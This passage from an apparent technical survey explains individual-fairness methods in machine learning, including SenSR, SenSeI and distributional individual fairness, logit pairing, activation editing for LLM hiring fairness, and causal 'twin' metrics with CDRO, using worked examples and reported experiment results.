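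Sinha and colleagues prove that, in the concave case, training with an imprecise search still approaches a point where the gradient is small, apart from an error proportional to the inaccuracy of the search. This error doesn't build up, but more training doesn't remove it, and it grows as λ falls towards the threshold for concavity. The result doesn't apply without concavity. Maity and colleagues note that convergence guarantees for this kind of training require an optimal inner solution, which a search stopped after a few steps is not guaranteed to find, and that work on training algorithms, including SenSR, typically doesn't address this. They propose a statistical test that treats the stopped search as part of its definition, but it applies to models that have already been trained.

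A search gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The changed people form a population, and if their average squared distance is within ε, the worst-case loss is at least their average loss. If the average squared distance exceeds ε, the same bound holds with ε replaced by that larger value. More steps and more starting points can raise the bound, but no number of failed searches proves that a model is fair. This matters more in training, which lowers the loss at the points that the search reaches, because a model can achieve low loss there either by being fair or by making high-loss points hard for the search to find.

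The dual value needs even more caution. It is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst case, for any λ, only if the maxima are exact, so it cannot serve as a certificate when the search is unfinished. After ten iterations of the slow search in the linear example, the changed people show an increase in loss of 0.106, which is a valid lower bound. Putting the same unfinished moves into the dual formula gives 0.60, which is not an upper bound because the true worst-case increase is 1.005.

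## Penalising changes in output instead of increases in loss

Yurochkin and colleagues defined fairness in SenSR in terms of the loss, so the definition depends on the training labels, which often record past decisions rather than the truth.

A lender never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that a model can inherit bias from such records and still be falsely claimed to be fair. In an experiment in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), switching some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative harmed fairness considerably more than underrepresenting the group did. Even when label bias was weak, leaving the group out of training could be fairer than including it.

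Suppose an employer has records of equally many men and women, all with the same experience. 80% of each group are actually suitable for the job, but past managers overlooked some of the women, so the records mark 80% of the men and only 50% of the women as suitable. The adversary can freely change anyone's gender, but nothing else. It gives everyone marked suitable the gender that the model scores lower, and everyone marked unsuitable the gender that the model scores higher. The model with the smallest worst-case loss then gives everybody a 65% chance of being suitable, the average of the biased labels, and its worst-case loss is 0.647. A model that gives everybody the true 80% has a worst-case loss of 0.708. With δ = 0.68, the model fitted to the managers' mistakes satisfies the original DRF condition and the correct model does not, although both treat men and women the same.

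### Distributional individual fairness

In SenSeI (Sensitive Set Invariance), Yurochkin and Sun took the labels out of the measure of fairness. Their adversary pairs each person $X$ with a counterpart $X'$ and tries to make the two outputs as different as possible:

$$R(h) = \sup_{\Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[d_y(h(X), h(X'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[d_x(X, X')\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

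Here $\Pi$ is any joint distribution of the pairs in which $X$ follows the actual population. A model satisfies distributional individual fairness (DIF) with tolerances ε and δ if $R(h) \le \delta$. The budget in DIF limits the average fair distance, whereas the budget in SenSR limits the average squared fair distance. If everyone moves equally far, a budget of 0.1 allows moves of 0.1 in DIF and 0.32 in SenSR.

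In the hiring example, a model that copies the records and gives men 80% and women 50% has $R = 0.3$, since changing anyone's gender changes the output by that much. This includes the women marked suitable, whom SenSR's adversary does not change because their loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.22 if they became men. Yurochkin and Sun call their condition stronger because similar outputs imply similar losses, while people with similar losses can have quite different outputs. An auditor can also calculate $R$ for applicants whose true outcome is unknown.

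The model that gives everybody 65% and the one that gives everybody 80% both have $R = 0$, as does a model that gives everybody zero. Yurochkin and Sun acknowledge that a model can perform poorly and still be perfectly fair by their definition.

Dwork and colleagues' condition also permits treating everybody identically. They left the choice among fair models to a separate measure of usefulness, and saw this as an advantage because advertisers with different goals can use the same public metric. For example, one advertiser may want customers with good credit and another may want customers with poor credit.

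Fleisher is less forgiving. Besides the college that rejects everybody, he describes a tool for predicting reoffending whose makers raise every defendant's risk score by the same large amount. Similar people still get similar scores, but all of them have grounds for complaint. Fleisher doubts that justice and fairness can be separated clearly enough to call the tool unjust but not unfair. On John Rawls's influential view, justice is fairness, and many accounts of fairness require treatment that nobody could reasonably reject. He adds that if the two could be separated in this way, the remaining notion of fairness would matter less for making machine learning ethical.

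His cases are a good reason never to report DIF on its own. They are a weaker objection to SenSeI as a training method, because it also minimises ordinary loss, which penalises rejecting good students and inflating risk scores as long as the labels are right. When the labels are wrong, separating the two goals is only a partial solution. In the hiring example, a model that minimises ordinary loss with $R = 0$ gives everybody 65%, the same answer as SenSR. Suitable men and women then both score too low, and a penalty on differences between the sexes can't detect this because their scores are equal.

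### The objective and the algorithm

SenSeI minimises the ordinary loss plus ρ times the penalty:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; X, Y)\big] + \rho R(h_\theta).$$

The supremum in $R$ ranges over all possible pairings, but the duality argument for the worst-case loss works here too, with the change in output in place of the loss:

$$R(h) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \big\{ d_y(h(X), h(x')) - \lambda\, d_x(X, x') \big\}\Big] \Big\}.$$

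The algorithm follows SenSR's four steps with changes to three of them.

1. Draw a batch of $B$ examples, as in SenSR.
2. Search for each person's worst counterpart. SenSR has the loss against the label $y_b$ and the squared distance in this formula:
$$x_b' = \arg\max_x \big\{ d_y(h_\theta(x_b), h_\theta(x)) - \lambda\, d_x(x_b, x) \big\}.$$
3. Update λ. The rule now averages plain distances and includes the weight ρ:
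$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big\{0,\; \lambda - \eta\rho\Big(\varepsilon - \frac1B \sum_{b=1}^B d_x(x_b, x_b')\Big)\Big\}.$$
4. Update θ. SenSR computes the loss at the changed points, while SenSeI computes it at the original points and adds the change in output:
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{b=1}^B \nabla_\theta \big\{ \ell(\theta; x_b, y_b) + \rho\, d_y(h_\theta(x_b), h_\theta(x_b')) \big\}.$$

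Step 4 removes SenSR's assumption that a person's label stays correct when her features change, because SenSeI uses each label only with the features it came with.

Yurochkin and Sun's experiments use different distances from those in their theory. Their $d_x$ is the quadratic form $(x-x')^\top \Sigma (x-x')$ without a square root, so in practice the budget applies to squared fair distance. The dual still holds, because its derivation uses no special property of distances. Their $d_y$ is the average squared difference between logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision with a single logit, an increase of 1 raises a probability from 50% to 73%, or from 98% to 99.3%, and the penalty is the same for both. The penalty therefore gives a lot of weight to differences between people about whom the model is already nearly certain.

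Using a squared difference in outputs also makes the search for a counterpart harder to start. The search begins at the person's own features, where the difference and its gradient are both zero, so gradient ascent never moves. IBM's SenSeI code avoids this by adding random noise before the first step. SenSR seldom has this problem, because the gradient of the loss is usually nonzero at the original features.

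Like SenSR, SenSeI relies on a search that may miss the worst counterpart. Wicker and colleagues argue that training with such searches gives no formal guarantee, and they train with an upper bound instead. Around each person they draw a box that contains everyone within the fixed distance that their variant of DIF allows, then compute a range that must contain the network's output for every point in the box. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. They add the width of the range to the loss. Because the width can't be smaller than the largest true change in output, a model can't get a low penalty just because a search would miss its worst outputs. However, the range may be much too wide. For example, if changing a name adds nothing to the distance, the box has no end in that direction unless the features have limits.

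### What ρ buys

The hiring example shows how ρ sets the exchange between accuracy and fairness. With the difference in probability as $d_y$, minimising the ordinary loss plus ρ times the gap between men and women gives these results:

| Training | Men's chance | Women's chance | Gap | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenSeI, ρ = 0 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 0.300 | 0.597 |
| SenSeI, ρ = 0.1 | 76.4% | 55.0% | 0.214 | 0.601 |
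| SenSeI, ρ = 0.2 | 71.9% | 59.6% | 0.123 | 0.615 |
| SenSeI, ρ = 0.3 | 66.7% | 63.8% | 0.028 | 0.639 |
| SenSeI, ρ ≥ 0.33 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 0 | 0.647 |
| SenSR | 65.0% | 65.0% | 0 | 0.647 |

The weight ρ sets how much the loss can rise for each reduction in the gap. At ρ = 0.2, training stops where closing the gap by one more percentage point would add about 0.002 to the loss, because beyond that point the loss would rise by more than the penalty falls. Each further reduction adds more to the loss than the one before. With a squared difference as $d_y$, no finite ρ would close the gap completely, because removing the last bit of difference barely reduces the penalty.

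Yurochkin and Sun found the same pattern in a synthetic task where points on the same horizontal line are comparable but their labels vary. As they raised ρ, a small network's decision boundary gradually turned towards the horizontal. SenSR produced a horizontal boundary for every budget they tried, including ε = 0, because moving points along the line uses none of the adversary's budget. They conclude that SenSR ties fairness to accuracy too tightly to allow intermediate trade-offs between them.

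SenSR's lack of an adjustable weight probably matters more here than its use of loss instead of outputs. SenSR minimises the ordinary loss plus the robustness gap, always with a weight of 1 on the gap. One could lower that weight, and in the hiring example any value below about 0.25 would leave men and women with different scores. So a weighted SenSR could also produce intermediate models, though it would still measure unfairness against the labels.

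A value of ρ is hard to interpret without the units of $d_y$. Yurochkin and Sun set ρ to 5 for their two text tasks and 40 for income prediction. In each case ρ multiplied squared differences in logits, so neither value can be read as the amount of accuracy traded for a percentage point of fairness.

### How DIF compares with Dwork's definition

Dwork's condition protects every pair of people, however far apart, while DIF limits the average change in output at one value of ε. Suppose a lender approves only applicants above a cut-off, and their fair distances from the cut-off are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two applicants on opposite sides of the cut-off and 0.002 apart have approval chances of 0 and 1, which badly violates Dwork's condition. Under DIF with ε = 0.01, the adversary does best by moving the nearest 14% of applicants, who are 0.07 from the cut-off on average, across it. The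 average change in output is 0.14, so the lender satisfies DIF with δ = 0.15.

The same example shows why Yurochkin and Sun call DIF stricter in some ways. If no applicant could move further than 0.01, only 1% of the decisions would change. DIF limits only the average distance, so the adversary can leave most applicants where they are and move others as far as 0.14, which changes 14 times as many decisions.

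Bounding $R$ at one ε also bounds it at larger budgets. As with the worst-case loss, each extra unit of budget adds no more than the one before, so $R$ can grow no faster than in proportion to the budget. A model with an average change of at most 0.05 at ε = 0.1 therefore has an average change of at most 0.1 at ε = 0.2. The bound does not shrink in proportion for smaller budgets, and the whole 0.05 may come from changes in output between people who are almost identical, as it does for the lender with the cut-off.

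DIF protects individuals in the same way as a small robustness gap does. Pairing each person with whichever counterpart within distance ε has the most different output stays within the budget, so the average change in output can't exceed δ. Now let $q$ be the share of people whose output changes by at least τ. They alone contribute at least $q\tau$ to the average, and nobody contributes a negative amount, so

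$$q\tau \le \delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q \le \frac{\delta}{\tau}.$$

The last step applies Markov's inequality. With δ = 0.05, at most 10% of people can have a comparable counterpart within ε whose output differs by 0.5 or more. The limit rises to 50% for differences of 0.1 or more, and to 100% for differences of 0.05 or more, where the bound rules nothing out. The bound can also be far above the true figure. For the lender, it allows up to 14% of applicants to have a counterpart within 0.01 who gets the opposite decision, but only 1% do.

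### Swapping words at random

An earlier method penalised differences in output without any search or fair metric. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, worked on a classifier of abusive comments that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, starts from a list of identity words and adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

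$$\rho \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{x_i'} \big| g(x_i) - g(x_i') \big|.$$

Here $g$ is the logit, and $x_i'$ is the comment with its identity words swapped for others from the list. To save time, training uses one random swap per comment.

With 35 words on the training list and ρ = 5, the average difference in predicted toxicity between versions of a non-toxic comment fell from 0.140 to 0.002, while the classifier's overall accuracy measure hardly changed. Both example sentences now scored 14%. For words left off the list, the difference fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. Replacing every listed word with the same neutral token removed the difference for those words by construction, but only reduced it to 0.090 for the others.

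Garg and colleagues also found that some swaps of identity words should change the output. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not. They applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where such cases should be rarer, but the difference in output after a swap still dropped on toxic comments, from 0.241 to 0.029. The network had learned nearly the same internal representation for all the identity words, so swapping them had little effect in either kind of comment. A network trained with the penalty on all comments, at ρ = 5, misclassified 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model had identified, and 27 of these had a swap that should have changed the output.

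The main difference between SenSeI and logit pairing is that SenSeI searches for the worst change. Suppose only one of the 34 possible swaps in a comment alters the score, by 0.9. The average change is then 0.026. In five passes through the data, the number Garg and colleagues used, logit pairing has a 14% chance of drawing that swap for that comment, whereas a successful search always finds it. Yurochkin and Sun still need a word list for this task, but they use it to learn a metric. They embed each comment together with its swapped versions and take the 25 main directions in which the versions differ. SenSeI can then perturb even comments that contain no listed word, where logit pairing has nothing to swap. However, it needs many more gradient calculations, and the worst points it finds may not correspond to any actual sentence. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*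 (2022) uses real words and extends the swaps to comments that mention several identities.

Comparing outputs doesn't require retraining. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (2021) takes a finished model's scores, links similar people in a graph, and smooths the scores along the links. If two linked people score 0.9 and 0.5, the simplest version minimises the squared changes to both scores plus a weight times the squared difference between the new scores. A weight of 1.5 brings them to 0.75 and 0.65. This needs no labels, but it cannot compare a person with a similar one who is missing from the data. *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (2022) found that these penalties can also help models cope with data from a new source, provided that the true relationship is smooth enough.

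### Language models

Penalising changes in output is harder with large language models, because two answers can differ in every sentence and still give the same advice. This difficulty disappears when the model only has to answer yes or no. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested hiring decisions with prompts that told the models not to discriminate. These instructions worked in simple tests but failed when the researchers added details such as a description of the company's culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

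Their remedy resembles the projector in SenSR's metric. At each layer they find a unit direction $u$ along which the model's internal activations differ by race or gender, and the midpoint $b$ between the two groups. They then replace each activation $v$ by

$$v - (u \cdot v - b)\,u,$$

which gives every candidate the same value along $u$. The differences fell below 2.5% in all cases and usually below 1%, even when the only hint of race was the name of a college. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) also edits activations, and measures success as SenSeI might, by the distance between the predicted probabilities for a person and a counterfactual version.

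For longer answers, researchers have trained models on paired prompts. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) made a small Llama model's job recommendations more consistent across equivalent prompts, using a change of gender as a test case. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared several penalties on about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. Like Garg and colleagues, they first had to decide which pairs should get the same answer, and they labelled the pairs accordingly.

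Response Matching, one of their penalties, is similar to logit pairing. It compares next-word probabilities under the two prompts, given the same text so far. It did well on forced-choice tests but much worse on free text, where the two answers began alike and then diverged. It also penalises harmless differences such as "he" and "she". Their most successful method on free text compares quality instead. It takes the answers written for a man and for a woman, rewrites one set so that both refer to the same person, and penalises any difference between the two sets' average scores from a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences).

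This is closer to SenSR, which also compares the quality of outputs rather than the outputs themselves, and it is open to the same objection, that the measure of quality may be biased. Demir and colleagues found that their reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. Scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt cancels a constant advantage of this kind, but any bias in which answers the model scores higher would remain, as biased labels do in SenSR.

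Ordinary reinforcement learning with that reward model made the answers more helpful but widened the differences between groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) likewise found that alignment training strengthened the influence of demographic details, favouring female and Black candidates and disadvantaging disabled ones. All of Demir and colleagues' penalties slowed the growth of the differences between groups, but none restored the even treatment the model had shown before reinforcement learning, when it was also much less helpful.

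## Perturbations that follow cause and effect

In both SenSR and SenSeI, the metric determines which versions of a person are comparable. The simplest metric lets the adversary change only the gender entry in a woman's record. But if gender affected her education and earnings, the new record doesn't show what they would have been had she been a man. SenSR's regression for Adult also shifts other features, but it shifts those that predict gender, which may not be the ones gender affects. Ehyaei and colleagues instead start from a model of such effects.

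### Twins

A structural causal model gives each feature an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that matters. Ehyaei and colleagues use an invented example with gender $G$ (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), education $E$ and income $I$:

$$E = G + U_E, \qquad I = G + 2E + U_I.$$

They interpret the noise terms $U_E$ and $U_I$ as a person's intrinsic talent for study and for earning. Both follow a standard normal distribution. Half the people are men, and being a man adds 1 to education and 3 to income (1 directly and 2 through education).

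A twin is the version of a person that these equations produce when gender changes and talent does not. For a man with education 1 and income 1, the calculation is:

1. Recover his noise terms from the equations, which gives $U_E = 1 - 1 = 0$ and $U_I = 1 - 1 - 2 = -2$.
2. Set $G$ to 0 and keep both noise terms.
3. Recompute the features, which gives $E = 0 + 0 = 0$ and $I = 0 + 0 - 2 = -2$.

So the twin of (man, 1, 1) is (woman, 0, −2). The average woman scores 0 on both scales, so this twin has average education and a low income. If gender influenced neither education nor income, the twin would be (woman, 1, 1), and changing the gender entry alone would be correct.

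Ordinary distance works badly in this example. Suppose we add up the differences in education and income and call two people similar if the total is below 0.1. The man and his twin are then 4 apart, although they differ only in gender and its effects. Even a tiny change in talent can exceed the threshold. If the man's talent for study rises by 0.05, his education rises by 0.05 and his income by 0.10. The total change is 0.15, so he would not count as similar to himself before the change.

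### Measuring distance between talents

Ehyaei and colleagues therefore define a *causally fair dissimilarity function* as one that assigns distance 0 between a person and any of their twins, and a small distance to any sufficiently small change in the noise terms of the non-sensitive features.

These requirements leave little freedom. If the function also obeys the triangle inequality, it can depend only on the non-sensitive noise terms. To see why, take any man and any woman. Replacing the man by his female twin is a move of length 0, so by the triangle inequality it cannot change his distance from the woman. The same argument lets us give any two people the same gender without changing the distance between them, and only their talents are left to compare. In the example, adding up absolute differences in talent gives

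$$d(x, x') = |\Delta E - \Delta G| + |\Delta I - \Delta G - 2\Delta E|,$$

where $\Delta$ marks the difference between the two people.

This distance is 0 between (man, 1, 1) and (woman, 0, −2), as it should be. It is 2 between (man, 1, 1) and (woman, 1, 1), because the woman reached the same education and income without the advantage that men have in the model, so her talents must be greater. A metric that ignores the gender column would put these two, the most obvious pair to compare, at distance 0.

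For linear equations, the causal approach still fits into SenSR's framework. If we add up squared differences in talent instead of absolute ones, the squared distance is $(x-x')^\top \Sigma\,(x-x')$ with

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 5 & -2 \\ -1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 3), the change that turns a woman into her male twin, gives zero. SenSR could use this matrix unchanged. Ehyaei and colleagues add a way to derive it from a causal model and an extension to nonlinear equations, for which no single matrix is enough.

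Sometimes the sensitive attribute itself has causes. If marital status is sensitive and depends on age, for example, Ehyaei and colleagues remove the link from age to marital status and let status vary independently of age. A twin can then be married at any age, including ages at which nobody in the data is married.

### The worst twin and a priced shift

The adversary can now do two things to each person: replace them with any twin at no cost, and shift the twin's noise terms at a cost. Write $x_i^a$ for the twin of person $i$ with sensitive attribute $a$, and $x_i^a(\Delta)$ for what the equations produce after adding $\Delta$ to that twin's non-sensitive noise terms. In the version worked out here, which charges plain fair distance, the adversary may shift people by at most $r$ on average. The duality theorem then states that the worst-case loss is

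$$L_r(\theta) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda r + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max_a \max_\Delta \big\{ \ell(\theta; x_i^a(\Delta), y_i) - \lambda \|\Delta\| \big\} \Big\}.$$

The theorem also covers other powers of the distance. With squared distance, $r^2$ corresponds to SenSR's budget ε.

The two maxima split the search into choosing a twin and shifting from that twin. The twins have to be compared after the shift, because the one with the highest loss at the start may not have the highest loss afterwards. For each set of talents, the proof defines a new loss equal to the highest loss over all the genders a person with those talents could have. This loss depends only on the talents, and two different sets of talents are always a positive distance apart, so it meets the condition in Blanchet and Murthy's theorem that SenSR's projectors violate.

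The split also makes computation easier. SenSR has to search the free directions by gradient ascent, whereas a program that works with twins can try both values of a binary attribute. It still has to search for the shift, but with squared Euclidean distance the penalty now curves in every remaining direction, so for smooth losses a high enough λ again guarantees that the objective has a single peak.

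When the equations and the score are both linear, even the search for a shift disappears. Suppose the loss is $h(y - \theta \cdot x)$ for regression or $h(y\,\theta \cdot x)$ for classification with labels 1 and −1, and let $L_h$ be the steepest slope of $h$. Then, provided that $h$ keeps or approaches that slope far from the centre, as the absolute and logistic losses do,

$$L_r(\theta) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max_a \ell(\theta; x_i^a, y_i) \;+\; r\, L_h \,\big\| (M^\top \theta)_{\text{non-sensitive}} \big\|_* .$$

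The matrix $M$ turns gender and talents into features. In the example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^\top\theta = \begin{pmatrix} \theta_G + \theta_E + 3\theta_I \\ \theta_E + 2\theta_I \\ \theta_I \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first entry of $M^\top\theta$ is the change in the score when a woman becomes her male twin. Each of the other two is the change when one of the talents rises by 1. The dual norm, marked by the star, is the largest change that a shift of length 1 can produce. If the distance is the sum of absolute differences, the dual norm is the larger of the absolute values of the last two entries.

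For a binary attribute, training on this formula requires evaluating each person twice, once as each twin, and adding a penalty on the weights. This takes far less computation than SenSR's searches.

The penalty has less to do with realistic individuals than its derivation suggests. Suppose a logistic model classifies everybody correctly by a margin of 5, and a unit of shift changes the margin by 1. With $r = 0.1$, the formula adds 0.1 to the average loss, but shifting everybody by 0.1 raises it by only 0.0007. To get close to 0.1, the adversary has to shift one person in a thousand by 100 and leave the rest alone. That raises the average loss by about 0.095, but nobody has a talent 100 standard deviations from the average. The worst-twin term, by contrast, uses only values that gender can take.

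### What it takes to cancel the effect of gender

A score equal to education alone gives the man in the example 1 and his twin 0. If his correct value is 1 and the loss is the absolute error, his ordinary loss is 0. With $r = 0.1$, the adversary replaces him with his twin, which does not count towards $r$, and lowers her talent for study by 0.1. This brings the score to −0.1 and the loss to 1.1. The formula also gives 1.1, which is 1 for the worst twin plus 0.1 for the shift.

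The score leaves out gender but is still unfair by this standard. Twins get equal scores only if $\theta_G + \theta_E + 3\theta_I = 0$, so a weight of 1 on education needs a weight of −1 on gender. The score $E - G + 1$ still gives the man the correct value of 1. His twin now gets 1 too, and the worst-case loss falls from 1.1 to 0.1.

| Weights on gender, education, income | Change when gender flips | Largest change per unit of shift |
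|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| (−4, 1, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 3, −1) | 0 | 1 |

The negative weight means that a man and a woman with the same education get different scores because of their gender. Earlier sections noted that the choice of Σ can permit such treatment, but the causal metric requires it for a score based on education. This raises a legal question because laws against sex discrimination often restrict this use of gender. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, prohibits lenders from discriminating on the basis of sex. A lender could argue that the adjustment removes an advantage instead of creating one, but the causal model does not determine whether a court would agree.

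The score in the last row of the table, $3E - I$, does not use the gender column. It equals $U_E - U_I$, so the effects of gender cancel out. But it falls as income rises, which makes it useless for most lenders. Every other score that omits gender and treats twins equally is a multiple of this one, so it either rises with education and falls with income or does the reverse. More features would allow more options, but each would still have to offset one effect of gender against another.

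### Causal and predictive directions

SenSR's sensitive direction, found by regression, is instead meant to capture the combination of features that best predicts gender, so that a model cannot use that combination as a substitute for the gender column. In the example, the two approaches give quite different directions.

When a woman becomes her male twin, education and income move along (1, 3). To predict gender from the same two features, a logistic regression with unlimited data would find

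$$\mathbb{P}(\text{man}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(I - E - 1)}},$$

so its direction is (−1, 1). The angle between the two directions is about 63 degrees. The negative weight on education may seem odd, since men in this model have more of it. But of two people with the same income, the one with less education is more likely to be a man, because being a man raises income directly as well.

The score $E + I$ does not change along (−1, 1), so an adversary limited to the predictive direction would find no unfairness, even though the score changes by 4 when gender flips. The score $3E - I$ is equal for all twins, but it changes by 4 when somebody moves by (−1, 1), so it would wrongly count as unfair under a metric built from the regression.

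Ignoring the predictive direction does not hide gender. Guessing "man" whenever $E + I$ exceeds 2 is right 74% of the time, and the best possible guess from both features is right 76% of the time. The projector removes one direction, but the other still contains most of the information about gender because education and income are correlated among people of the same gender. By contrast, $3E - I$ depends only on talents, which are independent of gender in this model, so its distribution is the same for men and women.

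These figures come from invented equations, so they show only that the two directions can differ. In real data, the size of the difference depends on the dataset and on the units of the features. The directions are the same when the features are uncorrelated within each gender and equally spread out. Preventing indirect use of gender is also a different aim from discounting the effects of gender, and a bank needs a causal model for the second.

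### Experiments on Adult, COMPAS and synthetic data

Ehyaei and colleagues measure unfairness with the unfair area index, the share of people for whom somebody within a given causal distance gets a different decision. At distance 0, this is the share whose twin gets a different decision. In the running example, if a lender approves everybody with education above 0.5, the index is 38% at distance 0 and 42% at distance 0.05.

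They trained logistic regressions with 100 random seeds. They compared their method, CDRO, with ordinary training, adversarial training that ignores causes, and a method by Ross and others that helps rejected applicants find a way to be accepted. Gender was the sensitive attribute in both real datasets.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Unfair area, distance 0.05 | Unfair area, distance 0.01 | Twin decided differently |
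|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 79% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Adult | Adversarial | 79% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Adult | Ross | 78% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Adult | CDRO | 73% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 68% | 26% | 23% | 22% |
| COMPAS | Adversarial | 67% | 20% | 17% | 16% |
| COMPAS | Ross | 67% | 33% | 30% | 30% |
| COMPAS | CDRO | 66% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Synthetic | Ordinary | 69% | 40% | 39% | 38% |
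| Synthetic | Adversarial | 67% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Synthetic | Ross | 69% | 44% | 43% | 43% |
| Synthetic | CDRO | 66% | 4% | 3% | 3% |

CDRO's most impressive result is on COMPAS, where it cut the share of twins with different decisions from 22% to 1% and lost only two percentage points of accuracy. However, the experiment treated race as an ordinary feature, so these figures don't measure the racial disparities COMPAS is best known for.

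On Adult, CDRO's gain in fairness looks small for the accuracy it lost. The ordinarily trained model treated only 2% of twins differently, and CDRO eliminated that 2% but was six points less accurate. A large majority of people in the original data are low earners. Unless the preprocessing changed that, a model that predicted a low income for everybody would have been more accurate than CDRO and would have had an unfair area of zero.

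The results on synthetic data can be checked against theory because the equations that generate the data are known. The sensitive attribute $A$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two other features are $X_1 = 2A + U_1$ and $X_2 = A - X_1 + U_2$. The chance of a positive label depends on $X_1 + X_2$, which equals $A + U_2$. The most accurate rule therefore predicts a positive label when $A + U_2$ is positive, and it treats 34% of twins differently, close to the 38% for ordinary training. The best rule that treats all twins alike uses $U_2$ alone and loses about two points of accuracy, while CDRO lost three.

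As in SenSR, the adversary keeps the label when it changes $A$, although in this model changing $A$ changes the chance of a positive label. The twin with $A = 0$ is less likely to succeed, but training still favours the same prediction for both. Whether that is right depends on whether the label measures merit or records the disadvantage that comes with $A = 0$, and the equations are consistent with either.

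None of these comparisons includes SenSR or SenSeI, so they don't show whether causal twins work better in practice than a sensitive subspace learned by regression. The index also uses the same fitted causal model as training. If that model gets the effects of gender wrong, CDRO equalises the wrong pairs of people and the index scores this as a success.

### A fixed limit around each twin

An average budget allows large shifts for a few people. Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) had earlier used a fixed limit for each person in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*. Their adversary may move a person to any twin and then anywhere within a set causal distance of that twin. When this distance is small, the permitted region is a separate ball around each twin.

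They first trained on the worst point in this region, which hardly helped. On Adult, a neural network trained this way treated 18% of twins differently, the same as an ordinarily trained one. One possible reason is that a gradient search moves in small steps, so it cannot easily jump from one ball to another. Their second method, CAPIFY, explicitly adds the loss on the worst twin to the ordinary loss. It also penalises the slope of the loss and how far the loss departs from a straight line nearby.

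On Adult, CAPIFY reduced the share of twins who got different decisions from 18% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. On COMPAS, the share fell from 17% to 1% and accuracy from 68% to 63%. The results were weaker on a semi-synthetic loan dataset, where the share fell only from 35% to 22% and accuracy dropped from 85% to 70%. On nonlinear synthetic data, accuracy fell from 71% to 45%, which is worse than random guessing, so the gain in fairness there means little. The authors acknowledge that there is no theoretical guarantee that the resulting classifier is individually fair.

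They also show how to repair a finished classifier by accepting every rejected person whose twin it accepts. Twins then always get the same decision, because the twin of a twin is the original person. In the running example, this lowers the cut-off for women from 0.5 to −0.5 and leaves it at 0.5 for men, so the repair uses gender as explicitly as a negative weight does.

For linear classifiers, the same paper derives the condition used above for equal treatment of twins, that the effects of gender on the score add up to zero. It adds that the classifier must then rely only on features that gender does not affect. This does not follow from the condition, since $E - G$ and $3E - I$ both satisfy it using features that gender affects.

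### Smaller sets of populations

CDRO uses causality only in the distance, so the adversary can still build populations that the equations would never generate, for example by making all the talented people women and all the others men. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) excludes such populations by allowing only those that follow the same equations with independent noise terms. It also requires the transport plan to move each noise term independently of the others.

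This makes the set smaller than earlier ones that preserved only the causal graph, which shows which features influence which. A graph shows that age affects education, but not how strongly. In simulations with these two features, using the graph alone instead of the full equations raised the worst-case average of their squared difference by 5.5% at radius 0.1 and by 29.6% at radius 0.4. For the sum of the two features, the increase was only about 1% even at the largest radius.

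Exact independence is hard to enforce, so the authors also propose a relaxed version that permits any plan but penalises dependence between the noise terms. With no penalty, this is ordinary optimal transport, and as the penalty grows without limit, it approaches the strict version. One can solve it by repeatedly replacing the difficult part of the problem with a linear approximation and applying Sinkhorn's algorithm, a standard fast method for transport problems.

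The paper mentions fairness only as a possible application, and it is doubtful that its method suits that purpose. If gender must stay independent of talent, the adversary can no longer choose the worst gender for each person. Suppose a model makes errors on the more talented half of applicants when they are women, and on the other half when they are men. CDRO's adversary can choose each applicant's gender separately, so it produces errors for everybody. An adversary restricted to independent noise terms can choose only the overall share of women, and every choice produces errors for half the applicants. Some of the discrimination cancels out, as it did in the average callback rates of the résumé experiment. A restriction that makes the populations more realistic can therefore weaken the test of individual treatment.

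### What the causal model assumes

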